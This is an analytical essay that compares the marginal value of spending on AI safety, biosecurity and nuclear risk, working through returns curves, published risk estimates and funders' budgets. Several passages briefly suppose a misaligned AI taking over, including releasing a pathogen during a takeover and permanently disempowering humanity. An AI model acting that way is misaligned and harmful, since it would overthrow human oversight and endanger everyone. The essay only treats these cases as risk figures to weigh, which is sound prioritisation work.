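# Comparing the marginal value of AI safety and other existential-risk work under different returns curves

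## What is being compared, and the calculation behind it

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what its future could have held. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term. Commonly cited examples include advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Donors and researchers who want to reduce these risks have limited money and staff, so they must decide which risk gets the next dollar or the next researcher. Many of them rate AI as the largest risk by a wide margin, but the next dollar may still do more good against a smaller risk with far less funding, because the first few million dollars in a field often buy more than the next few million. How much more they buy depends on how returns change as spending grows.

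Ajeya Cotra (2025) made this comparison in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, a short post from October 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money or careers. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, put existential risk at roughly 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. Cotra still advised that a number of generalists (people good at operations, analysis and getting things done) should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. Cotra thought biosecurity was much more neglected and offered plenty of straightforward work, such as stockpiling protective equipment and detecting pathogens, that could solve a large part of the problem. Such work was harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research.

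The biological figure of 1–3% came largely from a colleague, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the grantmaker's biosecurity programme. The philosopher David Thorstad immediately objected that there was not much evidence for existential risk from biology, and that people who worried about it rarely named a plausible scenario. Snyder-Beattie responded with the example of mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, against which natural defences might fail. This answers the complaint about scenarios but does not supply a probability, so the figure remains a specialist's judgement, and anyone who shares Thorstad's doubts will put it much lower.

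The forecaster Eli Lifland asked whether the 1–3% included biological catastrophes that AI helps to cause. Cotra guessed that it included people using AI tools to build worse weapons, but not a misaligned AI releasing a pathogen as part of a takeover. Defences against pathogens would help in the takeover case too, so the comparison somewhat favoured AI work, though Cotra did not think the effect was large. Lifland also objected that percentages of existential risk leave out other things that work on AI might change, such as who holds power afterwards or how good the future is if humanity survives. Cotra granted that this could be a strong reason to choose AI work for someone who found it compelling, but thought most generalists in AI were working on takeover and ordinary misuse, where the comparison with biology is close to like for like.

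Julian Hazell, in *JulianHazell's Quick takes*, endorsed the advice for people looking for their next job, and Tyler John had already argued that the next three to five entrepreneurial people undecided between the two fields should choose biology. John's reason differed from Cotra's. He thought biosecurity already had a clear plan and available funding but lacked people who could run a big project on their own. If so, one more capable person could be worth a great deal there, while one more dollar would be worth rather little. The calculation below works for either people or money, but only for one at a time.

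### Marginal and average value

Cotra's advice was about "the current margin". The marginal value of a field is the good done by one more unit of money or labour, given what people already spend there. Its average value is all the good done so far divided by all the spending so far.

Average and marginal cost-effectiveness can differ greatly. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an example from global health. In the 2000s, paying to vaccinate more children in sub-Saharan Africa could save a life for roughly $300 at 2025 prices. Large funders have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now open to individual donors cost about $3,000 per life. Vaccination is still excellent value on average, but a donor today can't get that average return on additional money.

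In a 2016 talk that compared doing good to mining for gold, Owen Cotton-Barratt made the same distinction between marginal and absolute priority. Suppose one site has a little gold near the surface and another has much more that is harder to reach. The first miner should go to the smaller deposit and the next ten to the larger one. Which site takes priority depends on whether one is planning the whole expedition or placing one miner. Likewise, AI safety could deserve the largest total budget of any existential-risk field even if the next dollar would do more good in biosecurity.

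A plan's average value is easily mistaken for its marginal value. In an interview with Snyder-Beattie, 80,000 Hours said his team thinks its biosecurity plan could cut the risk of the worst biological catastrophes by at least half. Halving a 2% risk removes one percentage point, the same as removing a twentieth of a 20% risk. But this estimate is for the entire plan, and it comes from the people who would fund it. Dividing the benefit by the cost gives the plan's average value, and the next dollar could do more or less good than that.

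### The three ratios and the identity

Most people who make these comparisons use the importance–tractability–neglectedness framework. By the EA Forum's history, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at the project that became Open Philanthropy, and Cotton-Barratt worked out the quantitative version in late 2014. It splits the good done by an extra dollar into a product of three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in spending) × (proportional increase in spending ÷ extra dollar)

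The ratios are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Their product is the good done per dollar, because the middle terms cancel. The only advantage of splitting the calculation this way is that the ratios are easier to estimate than the good done per dollar.

For existential risk the pieces take a simple form. Let r be the size of the risk and S the amount people have spent on reducing it. Let g(S) be the returns curve: the share of the risk that this spending removes. The work so far has then removed r × g(S) of risk. One more dollar raises g by its slope at the current level of spending, g′(S), so the marginal value is r × g′(S). Now multiply and divide by S, and write ε for S × g′(S):

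marginal value = r × g′(S) = r × ε / S

Here r is importance, ε is tractability and 1/S is neglectedness, because adding a dollar to S dollars is a proportional increase of 1/S. The result is the existential risk removed per dollar. Using it to compare two fields assumes that a percentage point of risk is equally bad whatever its source. Lifland's second objection was to this assumption.

Strictly, r is the risk that would exist if nobody worked on it, whereas a published estimate may describe the risk left after the work people expect. The difference is small if that work removes only a small share of the risk. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines tractability as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling effort would solve, whereas ε describes the effect of a very small proportional increase in effort. Under logarithmic returns,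 a doubling removes about 0.69 × ε of the risk (ln 2 is about 0.69), so a field where a doubling removes 10% has an ε of about 0.14. Either definition of tractability works if the same one is used for both fields.

The identity holds for any smooth returns curve when S is above zero, so it cannot show that an extra dollar does more good in neglected fields. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* notes that neglectedness is one over total resources, whatever one believes about returns, so any such belief has to enter through tractability. A returns curve is an assumption about how ε changes with S. If ε is the same at every level of spending, a field with a tenth of the money offers ten times the marginal value per dollar for a risk of the same size. If ε is proportional to S, that advantage disappears.

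Low spending and low tractability may also tend to go together. The same post describes a world where all other funders share one's values, know the facts and send money wherever it does most good. They would shift money between causes until a further dollar did equal good in every cause they funded, so a small budget would not mean that extra money did more good there. Real funders fall well short of this, but some may know things an outsider does not, and a small biosecurity budget could partly reflect doubts like Thorstad's. John, however, suspected that people were choosing AI because it carries status and builds careers. To the extent that the field is small for that reason, the shortage of people in biosecurity is little evidence of how tractable the work is.

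### A running example

In a hypothetical case, AI risk is 20%, and people have spent $500 million on reducing it. Biological risk is 2%, with $50 million spent. The risk ratio, AI risk divided by biological risk, is 10. The spending gap, AI spending divided by biosecurity spending, is also 10.

If returns are logarithmic and ε is 0.1 in both fields, the marginal value of AI safety is 0.20 × 0.1 ÷ 500 million, and that of biosecurity is 0.02 × 0.1 ÷ 50 million. Both equal 4 parts in 100 billion per dollar, so a further $1 million removes about 0.004 percentage points of existential risk in either field. The example is designed to produce this tie. If any other curve is applied to both fields, one will have a higher marginal value than the other, barring a coincidence.

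Dividing one marginal value by the other gives a form that needs no absolute figures:

value of an AI dollar ÷ value of a biosecurity dollar = risk ratio × (ε for AI ÷ ε for biosecurity) ÷ spending gap

The break-even gap is the spending gap at which this equals 1. If both fields are equally tractable, it equals the risk ratio, which is 10 here. A wider gap favours biosecurity, and a narrower one favours AI safety.

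Cotra's ranges give a risk ratio between about 7 (20% against 3%) and 30 (30% against 1%). If the two fields are equally tractable, AI would need between about 7 and 30 times biosecurity's resources before the next unit did more good in biosecurity. The post gives no spending figures, so it leaves open whether the real gap is that wide. But its argument also rests partly on tractability. If the straightforward work in biosecurity makes that field three times as tractable as AI, AI would need only about 2 to 10 times biosecurity's resources.

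### Four shapes for the returns curve

A returns curve plots the share of the risk removed against spending. Marginal value depends on how steep the curve is at the current level of spending.

On a linear returns curve, every dollar removes the same share of the risk, however much has already been spent. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a huge pile of trash in a back yard, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed. One commenter objected that only so many trucks fit in a yard, so returns may not stay linear even in this case. When returns are linear, neglectedness doesn't affect the comparison, which depends only on the size of each risk and the share of it that a dollar removes.

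A logarithmic curve rises steeply and then flattens, with each doubling of spending adding the same amount of progress. Doubling a $10 billion field costs ten times as much as doubling a $1 billion field and produces the same proportional progress. 80,000 Hours considers this the most plausible shape for broad problem areas, though returns might diminish somewhat faster or slower. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt links the shape to not knowing in advance how hard a problem is.

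Other fields may achieve almost nothing until they reach a certain size. Their curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at first, steep around a critical mass of spending, then flat again. A commenter on the tractability post gave the example of the search for a COVID vaccine. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have bought an appreciable chance of developing a vaccine and supplying it to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

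A convex curve bends upwards, so each dollar achieves more than the one before. Spending on building a movement might have returns like this if each new member makes the next one cheaper to recruit. No field can remove more than the whole of a risk, so its returns curve can be convex only over a limited range of spending.

The table puts both fields of the running example on the same curve, with AI ten times further along it.

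| Curve | Marginal value as spending grows | Tractability (ε) as spending grows | AI dollar against biosecurity dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant | Rises in proportion | 10 times as valuable |
| Logarithmic | Falls as 1/S | Constant | Equal |
| S-shaped | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | Depends on where $50 million and $500 million lie |
| Convex | Rises | Rises more than in proportion | More than 10 times as valuable |

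Biosecurity does not win outright in any of these rows. With these figures, it would come out ahead only if returns diminished faster than logarithmically, AI spending were on the flat top of an S-shaped curve, or biosecurity were the more tractable field to begin with.

### The steps in order

1. Choose the resource, dollars or researchers, and draw the boundary of each problem so that the risk and the spending refer to the same thing.
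2. Choose a figure for each risk, over the same period and with the same treatment of overlaps such as AI-assisted bioweapons, and divide to get the risk ratio.
3. Count what people already spend on each risk by the same rules, and divide to get the spending gap.
4. Choose a returns curve for each field and work out ε at its present level of spending. The two fields need not share a curve.
5. Compute r × ε / S for each field, or compare the spending gap with the break-even gap.
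6. Change the risk figures, the spending counts and the curves, separately and then together, and see whether the ranking flips.

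## Choosing the risk estimates

The running example has a risk ratio of 10, but published estimates imply ratios from about 0.5 to 100. Part of that spread is real disagreement, and the rest arises because forecasters estimated different things. A usable ratio should therefore compare two figures for the same outcome over the same years, preferably from the same people.

### The main published figures

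The best-known figures come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's best guesses for the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years were 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that nuclear risk had risen but that it was unclear whether pandemic and AI risk had risen or fallen. Ord gave no new numbers because none of the risks had moved far and the old figures were already rounded, usually to the nearest factor of 10. This rounding can put each figure out by a factor of about three, so an AI-to-nuclear ratio of 100 could have been anywhere from about 10 to 1,000 before rounding.

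In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts), forecast alone, then argued in teams. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast. The institute and Rose Hadshar reported the AI results, and the institute reported the nuclear results separately. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and "catastrophe" meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

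The organisers asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey, not in the main tournament, because they feared that open discussion would spread dangerous ideas. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final round. Bridget Williams and the institute caution that these experts are unlikely to represent their field, since they were recruited partly through existential-risk organisations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has the newest figures that cover both AI and other risks, from a survey of its expert panel in May and June 2026. The survey used the tournament's definition of catastrophe and two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe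 by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. The institute also calculated AI's share of each expert's total catastrophic risk. The median share was roughly 30% in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one, so AI risk was about 0.4 times all other risks combined under slow progress and about 2 times under rapid progress. The ratio to any single other risk would be higher.

In the table, the number in brackets is the ratio of AI risk to the risk in that column.

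| Forecasters | Outcome | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | AI ÷ all other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 3.3% (3) | 0.1% (100) | 1.5 |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% (38) | 0.074% (5) | 0.6 |
| 2022 tournament, experts on each risk | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1.01%, all pathogens (3) | 0.55% (5) | – |
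| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% (3) | 4% (0.5) | 0.3 |
| 2022 tournament, experts on each risk | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | – | 8% (1.5) | – |
| 2026 panel, slow AI progress | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | – | – | 0.4 |
| 2026 panel, rapid AI progress | Catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | – | – | 2 |

Dividing one median by another gives a rough ratio, and in the expert rows the two medians come from different groups, since AI experts rated AI and nuclear experts rated nuclear war. The tournament is also old, as its forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

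Several other recent surveys cover only one side of the ratio. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question did not single out AI, and commenters pointed out that the invitation list favoured people already worried about it. Dividing that 25% by the superforecasters' 0.01% for engineered pathogens gives a ratio of 2,500, which mostly reflects the difference between the two groups of respondents. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a median expert estimate of 5% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Its threshold for a catastrophe was 10 million deaths, about an eightieth of the tournament's, so that 5% can't be the denominator for an AI extinction estimate either.

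### Extinction, catastrophe or permanent loss

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Their medians imply that about 1 in 6 AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes and 1 in 80 caused by engineered pathogens. Forecasters noted that a nuclear war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and spare remote populations. One of their main disagreements was how severe a nuclear winter would be. Ratios based on catastrophe estimates make AI look relatively smaller than ratios based on extinction estimates do, so they are a poor fit for anyone who cares mainly about extinction.

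Existential risk is broader than extinction, and the difference matters most for AI. In the comments on the survey of AI safety leaders, participants quoted researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. If the 20% AI risk in the running example is all takeover risk, 5 percentage points of it are extinction risk. If the 2% biological risk is all extinction risk, the ratio of AI risk to biological risk is 10 when every takeover counts as a permanent loss and 2.5 when only extinction counts. Some of the leaders said that permanent disempowerment need not be bad if human values survive it, which would put the ratio between the two.

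The tournament's organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first in their final answers. The institute and Hadshar suggest that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even though they thought nuclear risk should get more in total.

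### Total risk and the part that work can avert

Part of a risk may be unavoidable at any realistic level of spending. If half of the 20% risk from AI and a tenth of the 2% risk from biology would remain however much people spent, the avertable risks are 10% and 1.8%, and the ratio of AI risk to biological risk falls from 10 to about 5.6.

This correction is easy to make twice by mistake. In the formula r × ε / S, tractability ε is a share of r. If r is the total risk, a large unavoidable part already lowers ε, so reducing r as well would count that part against AI twice. A user can work with either total risk or avertable risk, as long as ε is a share of the same quantity.

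Published figures also differ in how much future safety work they assume. The tournament asked for all-things-considered forecasts, so participants had to guess which policies governments would adopt. Some gave low AI figures partly because they expected the safety field to keep growing. Suppose the published risks are 20% for AI and 2% for biology, and these figures assume that future work will remove a third of the AI risk and a tenth of the biological risk. Without that work, the risks would be 30% and about 2.2%, a ratio of 13.5 instead of 10. The published figures need no adjustment if the user measures tractability relative to the remaining risk, as 80,000 Hours does.

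A few researchers ask about both cases. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trajectories. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts thought some mitigations could make the harms less severe but would leave their probability above 10%. These numbers are not in the table because they cover a five-year window and use a looser idea of catastrophe, but they suggest that the gap between "before" and "after" may be modest for AI.

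### Where AI risk and biological risk overlap

A pandemic started by people who used AI to design the pathogen could count as either an AI risk or a biological risk, and the overlap may be large. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if large language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a model of attacks by lone individuals in which AI help raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%.

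Epidemics of that size are far from extinction, but if the same fivefold increase applied to the biological risk in the running example, four fifths of the 2%, or 1.6 points, would depend on AI. If the 20% for AI excludes bioweapons, the ratio is 20 ÷ 2 = 10. Counting the 1.6 points as AI risk instead raises the ratio to 21.6 ÷ 0.4 = 54, more than five times as high, although the total risk is the same.

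Counting the 1.6 points on both sides gives 21.6 ÷ 2, or about 11. The points belong on both sides because each field's r should include all the risk its work can reduce. For example, stockpiled masks protect people from an AI-designed pathogen, and so do safeguards that stop a model from helping to design one. A sum of total existential risk should count these points only once.

The same rule applies to pathogens released by an AI during a takeover, which Cotra's biological figure probably left out. Suppose good biodefence would stop one takeover in twenty. Another 1 point of risk then also belongs on the biological side, and the ratio drops from about 11 to about 7. A takeover counts only if biodefence would make it fail, since an AI blocked on one route may use another.

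### Time windows and AI timelines

Both risk estimates must cover the same period. By the superforecasters' median estimates, AI was a tenth as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2030, three times as likely by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100. Dividing their AI estimate for 2100 by their nuclear estimate for 2050 would give a ratio of 38.

Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, complicates the choice of window. It might kill everyone, or it might bring defences that make pandemics and nuclear war much less dangerous. In either case, biosecurity work done now mainly reduces risk in the years before transformative AI arrives.

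Suppose the 2% biological risk is spread evenly over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 and disappears once transformative AI exists. The AI safety leaders' median date for AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033. If transformative AI came at the start of that year, only 6 years of biological risk, or about 0.16%, would count, and the ratio would rise from 10 to over 120. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median superforecaster date of 2047 for a related milestone, AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Using that date, 20 years would count and the ratio would be about 37.

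Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives early also raises the ratio's numerator, the estimate of AI risk. After the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2% to 6% on the same assumption.

These calculations probably overstate the effect, because biological risk is unlikely to be spread evenly over time. If AI makes pathogens easier to design, much of the danger falls in the few years when models are good enough to help an attacker but defences have not caught up. Cotra also said that the 1–3% for biology already allowed for short timelines, so discounting that figure again would count the effect twice. The dates are very uncertain too. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group known for short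 timelines, gave an 80% range for superintelligence of 2027 to 2195. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### How well grounded the figures are

The tournament gives some support to Thorstad's doubts about the biological figure. Its biorisk experts put extinction risk from pathogens about 80 times as high as the superforecasters did, yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about specific routes, such as lab escapes and bioweapons attacks. Williams and the institute suggest that one or both groups may not have connected their overall figure to the routes, or that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. Snyder-Beattie's example of mirror life does not explain why the groups disagreed so much more about the overall risk than about the specific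 routes.

The AI figures are no firmer. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through the question together. The worried group put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument in the tournament changed neither side's estimates much. Track records don't yet settle the matter, because the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

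Doubting both risk estimates need not change the ranking. Someone who thinks forecasters exaggerate every risk tenfold will divide both figures by 10, which leaves their ratio unchanged. But if a reader adjusts only one estimate, the ratio changes by the same factor. For example, a reader who accepts the 20% figure for AI but follows Thorstad in cutting the biological figure to 0.2% gets a ratio of 100.

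### Using a range

A user who can't choose between estimates should average each risk across them before taking the ratio. Suppose the user gives equal weight to the running example (20% and 2%) and to the superforecasters' extinction figures (0.38% and 0.01%). The two ratios are 10 and 38, which average 24, but the average risks are about 10.2% and 1.0%, a ratio of only 10. Averaging the risks first is correct, at least if tractability is the same on both views, because marginal value is then proportional to the size of the risk. If the superforecasters are right, a dollar does little good in either field, so their high ratio should carry little weight.

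The choice of average also matters. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean is about 1.5%. The arithmetic mean, weighted by how much the user trusts each group, is the correct one for calculating expected good done. The worried group's estimate largely determines that mean, so choosing the weights carefully matters more than adding decimal places to the estimates.

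The ends of the range are still worth keeping. For extinction or existential catastrophe, the table's estimates of AI risk are 3 to 38 times those for engineered pandemics and 5 to 100 times those for nuclear war. If the fields are equally tractable, every estimate would favour AI safety over biosecurity when the spending gap is below 3, and biosecurity when it is above 38. The choice of estimate affects the result only when the gap is between those values.

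## Counting what is already spent

In one large funder's grants, the ratio of AI safety spending to biosecurity spending is about 5, which is within the range of 3 to 38 where the choice of risk estimate matters. The ratio is far below 1 in other counts because they include other funders, other kinds of work or other years.

### One funder's figures for both fields

The most direct comparison comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The grantmaker committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). Its biosecurity grants came to $30 million and $65 million. It therefore committed about 5.6 times as much to AI as to biosecurity in 2024, and 5.4 times as much in 2025.

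Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026, and by early September it had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. The ratio of these figures is about 6.7, but the first covers twelve months and the second a little over eight. If biosecurity grants continued at the same pace, they would reach about $220 million by the end of December, and the ratio would be about 4.6. Grants arrive unevenly, though. The AI portfolio received $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

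These totals count commitments, which are paid out later. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three. A grant in the 2026 total may therefore pay a salary in 2028. Since both portfolios have grown at similar rates, counting commitments probably distorts the totals more than the gap between them.

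Other people's tallies of the same grants differ too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of AI safety funders, puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million. It adds $324.3 million from a public list of AI grants to $85.0 million from a list for a broader catastrophic-risk fund. The total from the AI list alone is 5.0 times the $65 million for biosecurity, and the total from both lists is 6.3 times that amount. This disagreement is small compared with those that follow.

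### Philanthropic money or all money

Manifund lists thirteen funders, and their AI safety giving adds up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026.

| Funder of AI safety | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
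| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

Some dollars may be counted twice, since Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants. Manifund doesn't think this changes the overall picture much. Some of the 2026 figures are also uncertain, which is a bigger worry. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring material that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by 1 November it had not published a list. That programme also covers cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and defences against biological threats, so part of the $250 million may belong in the biosecurity column.

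The gap also depends on the funder's priorities. According to one breakdown, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants gave about $29 million to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity, a ratio of about 11 to 1, which is twice Coefficient's.

Spending by companies and governments is harder to count. Manifund's total excludes a pledge by the chipmaker NVIDIA of computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools over £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funds. The US research agencies DARPA and NSF are offering university teams awards of about $1.5 million each for work on interpreting and controlling AI.

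None of this includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could be the largest omission. Suppose those teams employ 500 people at $1 million a year each, including salaries and computing. Adding their $500 million would almost double the 2025 total. Some of the work also makes products more reliable and easier to sell, so someone using the estimate might not want to count all of it.

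Whether we count only philanthropic spending or all spending matters far more for nuclear risk. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private giving at about $47 million a year, using data for 2014–2020. About $15 million of that came from the MacArthur Foundation, which has since left the field. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* gives a later figure of about $35 million, and a guess of roughly $10 billion a year for government spending on reducing nuclear risk.

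How much MacArthur's departure raises the value of the next dollar depends on whether we count only philanthropy or all spending on nuclear risk. Under logarithmic returns, marginal value is inversely proportional to spending, so cutting $15 million from $47 million in philanthropic funding makes the next dollar 47% more valuable. But one EA Forum commenter estimated total spending on nuclear risk at about $4 billion a year, based on an earlier 80,000 Hours range of $1–10 billion. On that estimate, philanthropy is about 1% of the total, and losing MacArthur makes the next dollar about 0.4% more valuable.

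Another commenter replied that most of the government money has little to do with preventing nuclear war. The largest grant under "nuclear issues" in one funding database paid for storing spent reactor fuel in Maryland. The first commenter answered that much of the rest is relevant, because preventing the spread of weapons and bomb material makes nuclear war less likely.

Both have a point, and the answer depends on whether governments already fund what the next donation would fund. 80,000 Hours thinks government programmes concentrate on terrorism and proliferation, with little aimed at a large war between existing nuclear powers. Toma adds that private money pays for independent research and public pressure, which governments have less reason to fund. A donor can reasonably leave out most of the government budget when funding that work, but not when helping to secure bomb material, which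 governments have funded for decades.

This choice can decide the comparison with AI. The 2025 AI total of $566 million is 16 times the $35 million of nuclear philanthropy, and at ratios between 5 and 100 the answer depends on the risk estimate. If the full $10 billion is counted on the nuclear side, the ratio falls to about 0.06, and every estimate of extinction or existential risk in the previous section's table would favour AI safety.

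### Targeted work or anything that helps

Biosecurity has the same problem with governments, and it is also harder to tell which work counts as biosecurity. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites an April 2024 estimate that the world spends around $130 billion a year on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks. By that estimate, about $1 billion came from foundations, led by the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation with over $300 million each. Only about 4% of the foundation money, some $40 million, went to priorities tied to the worst pandemics. Most of the rest paid for vaccines, disease surveillance, treatments and research on how pathogens cause illness.

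Governments also spend mostly on the wider kind of work. According to 80,000 Hours, US biodefence spending rose from about $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026. The *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* from ASPR, the US health department's office for emergency preparedness, lists some of this spending. In 2026 the office has $1.05 billion for developing vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures, $850 million for Project BioShield, which helps bring such products to the national stockpile, and $1 billion for the stockpile. The 2027 request would raise a separate line for pandemic preparedness from $10 million to $327 million. That increase is about twice what Coefficient had committed to biosecurity by September. But ASPR has not adjusted the figures to make the years comparable, so an increase in one line may only reflect money moved from another.

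Government budgets are also easy to misread. The April 2024 estimate at first treated $88.2 billion as the yearly US biodefence budget, but the White House budget office had described that sum as a request for money "available over five years" (OMB 2023). The misreading put the US share at about 90% of the roughly $100 billion that governments were thought to spend. After a commenter caught the mistake, a better yearly figure of about $24 billion brought the share down to around 25%. Even that share is uncertain, because the author had based the $100 billion partly on the misread number and later called it an upper bound. Anyone using a budget figure should check how many years it covers and whether the legislature approved it.

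The next table keeps the AI count narrow and widens the biosecurity count row by row.

| What counts as biosecurity spending | AI safety | Biosecurity | Spending gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder's grants, 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| All foundations, any outbreak work | $566 million | about $1 billion | 0.6 |
| US government biodefence, 2026 | $1.85 billion | $27 billion | 0.07 |
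| Worldwide spending on outbreaks | $566 million | about $130 billion | 0.004 |

The lower rows aren't fair comparisons, because they compare work aimed at AI catastrophe with almost anything that helps with infectious disease, and some biosecurity figures are several years older than the AI ones. A matching count for AI would have to include ordinary cybersecurity, commercial software testing and much of what companies spend to make their models reliable. Until someone makes that count, the first row is the best guide to the gap in targeted work, although it reflects one grantmaker's priorities.

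Some projects fall inside both fields. The British government is putting £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and model access instead of cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). Whether this counts as AI or biosecurity spending depends on what each field's risk figure includes. If both figures include pathogens designed with AI, the lab's budget belongs in both spending counts, to the extent that its work reduces each risk. If the AI figure leaves out bioweapons, the lab counts only as biosecurity.

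A company's list price for computing credits may be well above what the computing costs it to provide, and a lab can't use credits to hire a virologist. Counting the full £200 million as cash would probably overstate how far the field has moved along its returns curve.

### This year, so far or still to come

All the figures above are yearly, but the returns curve g(S) depends on total spending so far. Suppose one field has spent $100 million a year for ten years and another has spent $100 million in its first year. The older field has spent ten times as much in total and has probably used up more of its best opportunities. Yearly figures give the right gap only if the two fields have grown at about the same pace.

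Manifund's *Trace*, a public database of grants, tracks $3.5 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2007. This total is rough, because an AI system assigned most of the cause labels and some of the funder totals are guesses. Old spending can lose its value. Masks in a stockpile expire, and a study of how to control a 2021 language model may be of little use for a 2026 one. For a user who thinks most past work is out of date, it makes sense to count only the last few years.

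For many projects, neglectedness should depend on expected future spending instead of past spending. A commenter asked about this on *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, a study of nuclear giving by Christian Ruhl of the charity Founders Pledge. If another donor would fund a project next year anyway, funding it now only starts it a year earlier. The extra year could still be worth a lot if the risk may arrive at any time, but it is worth less than the whole project.

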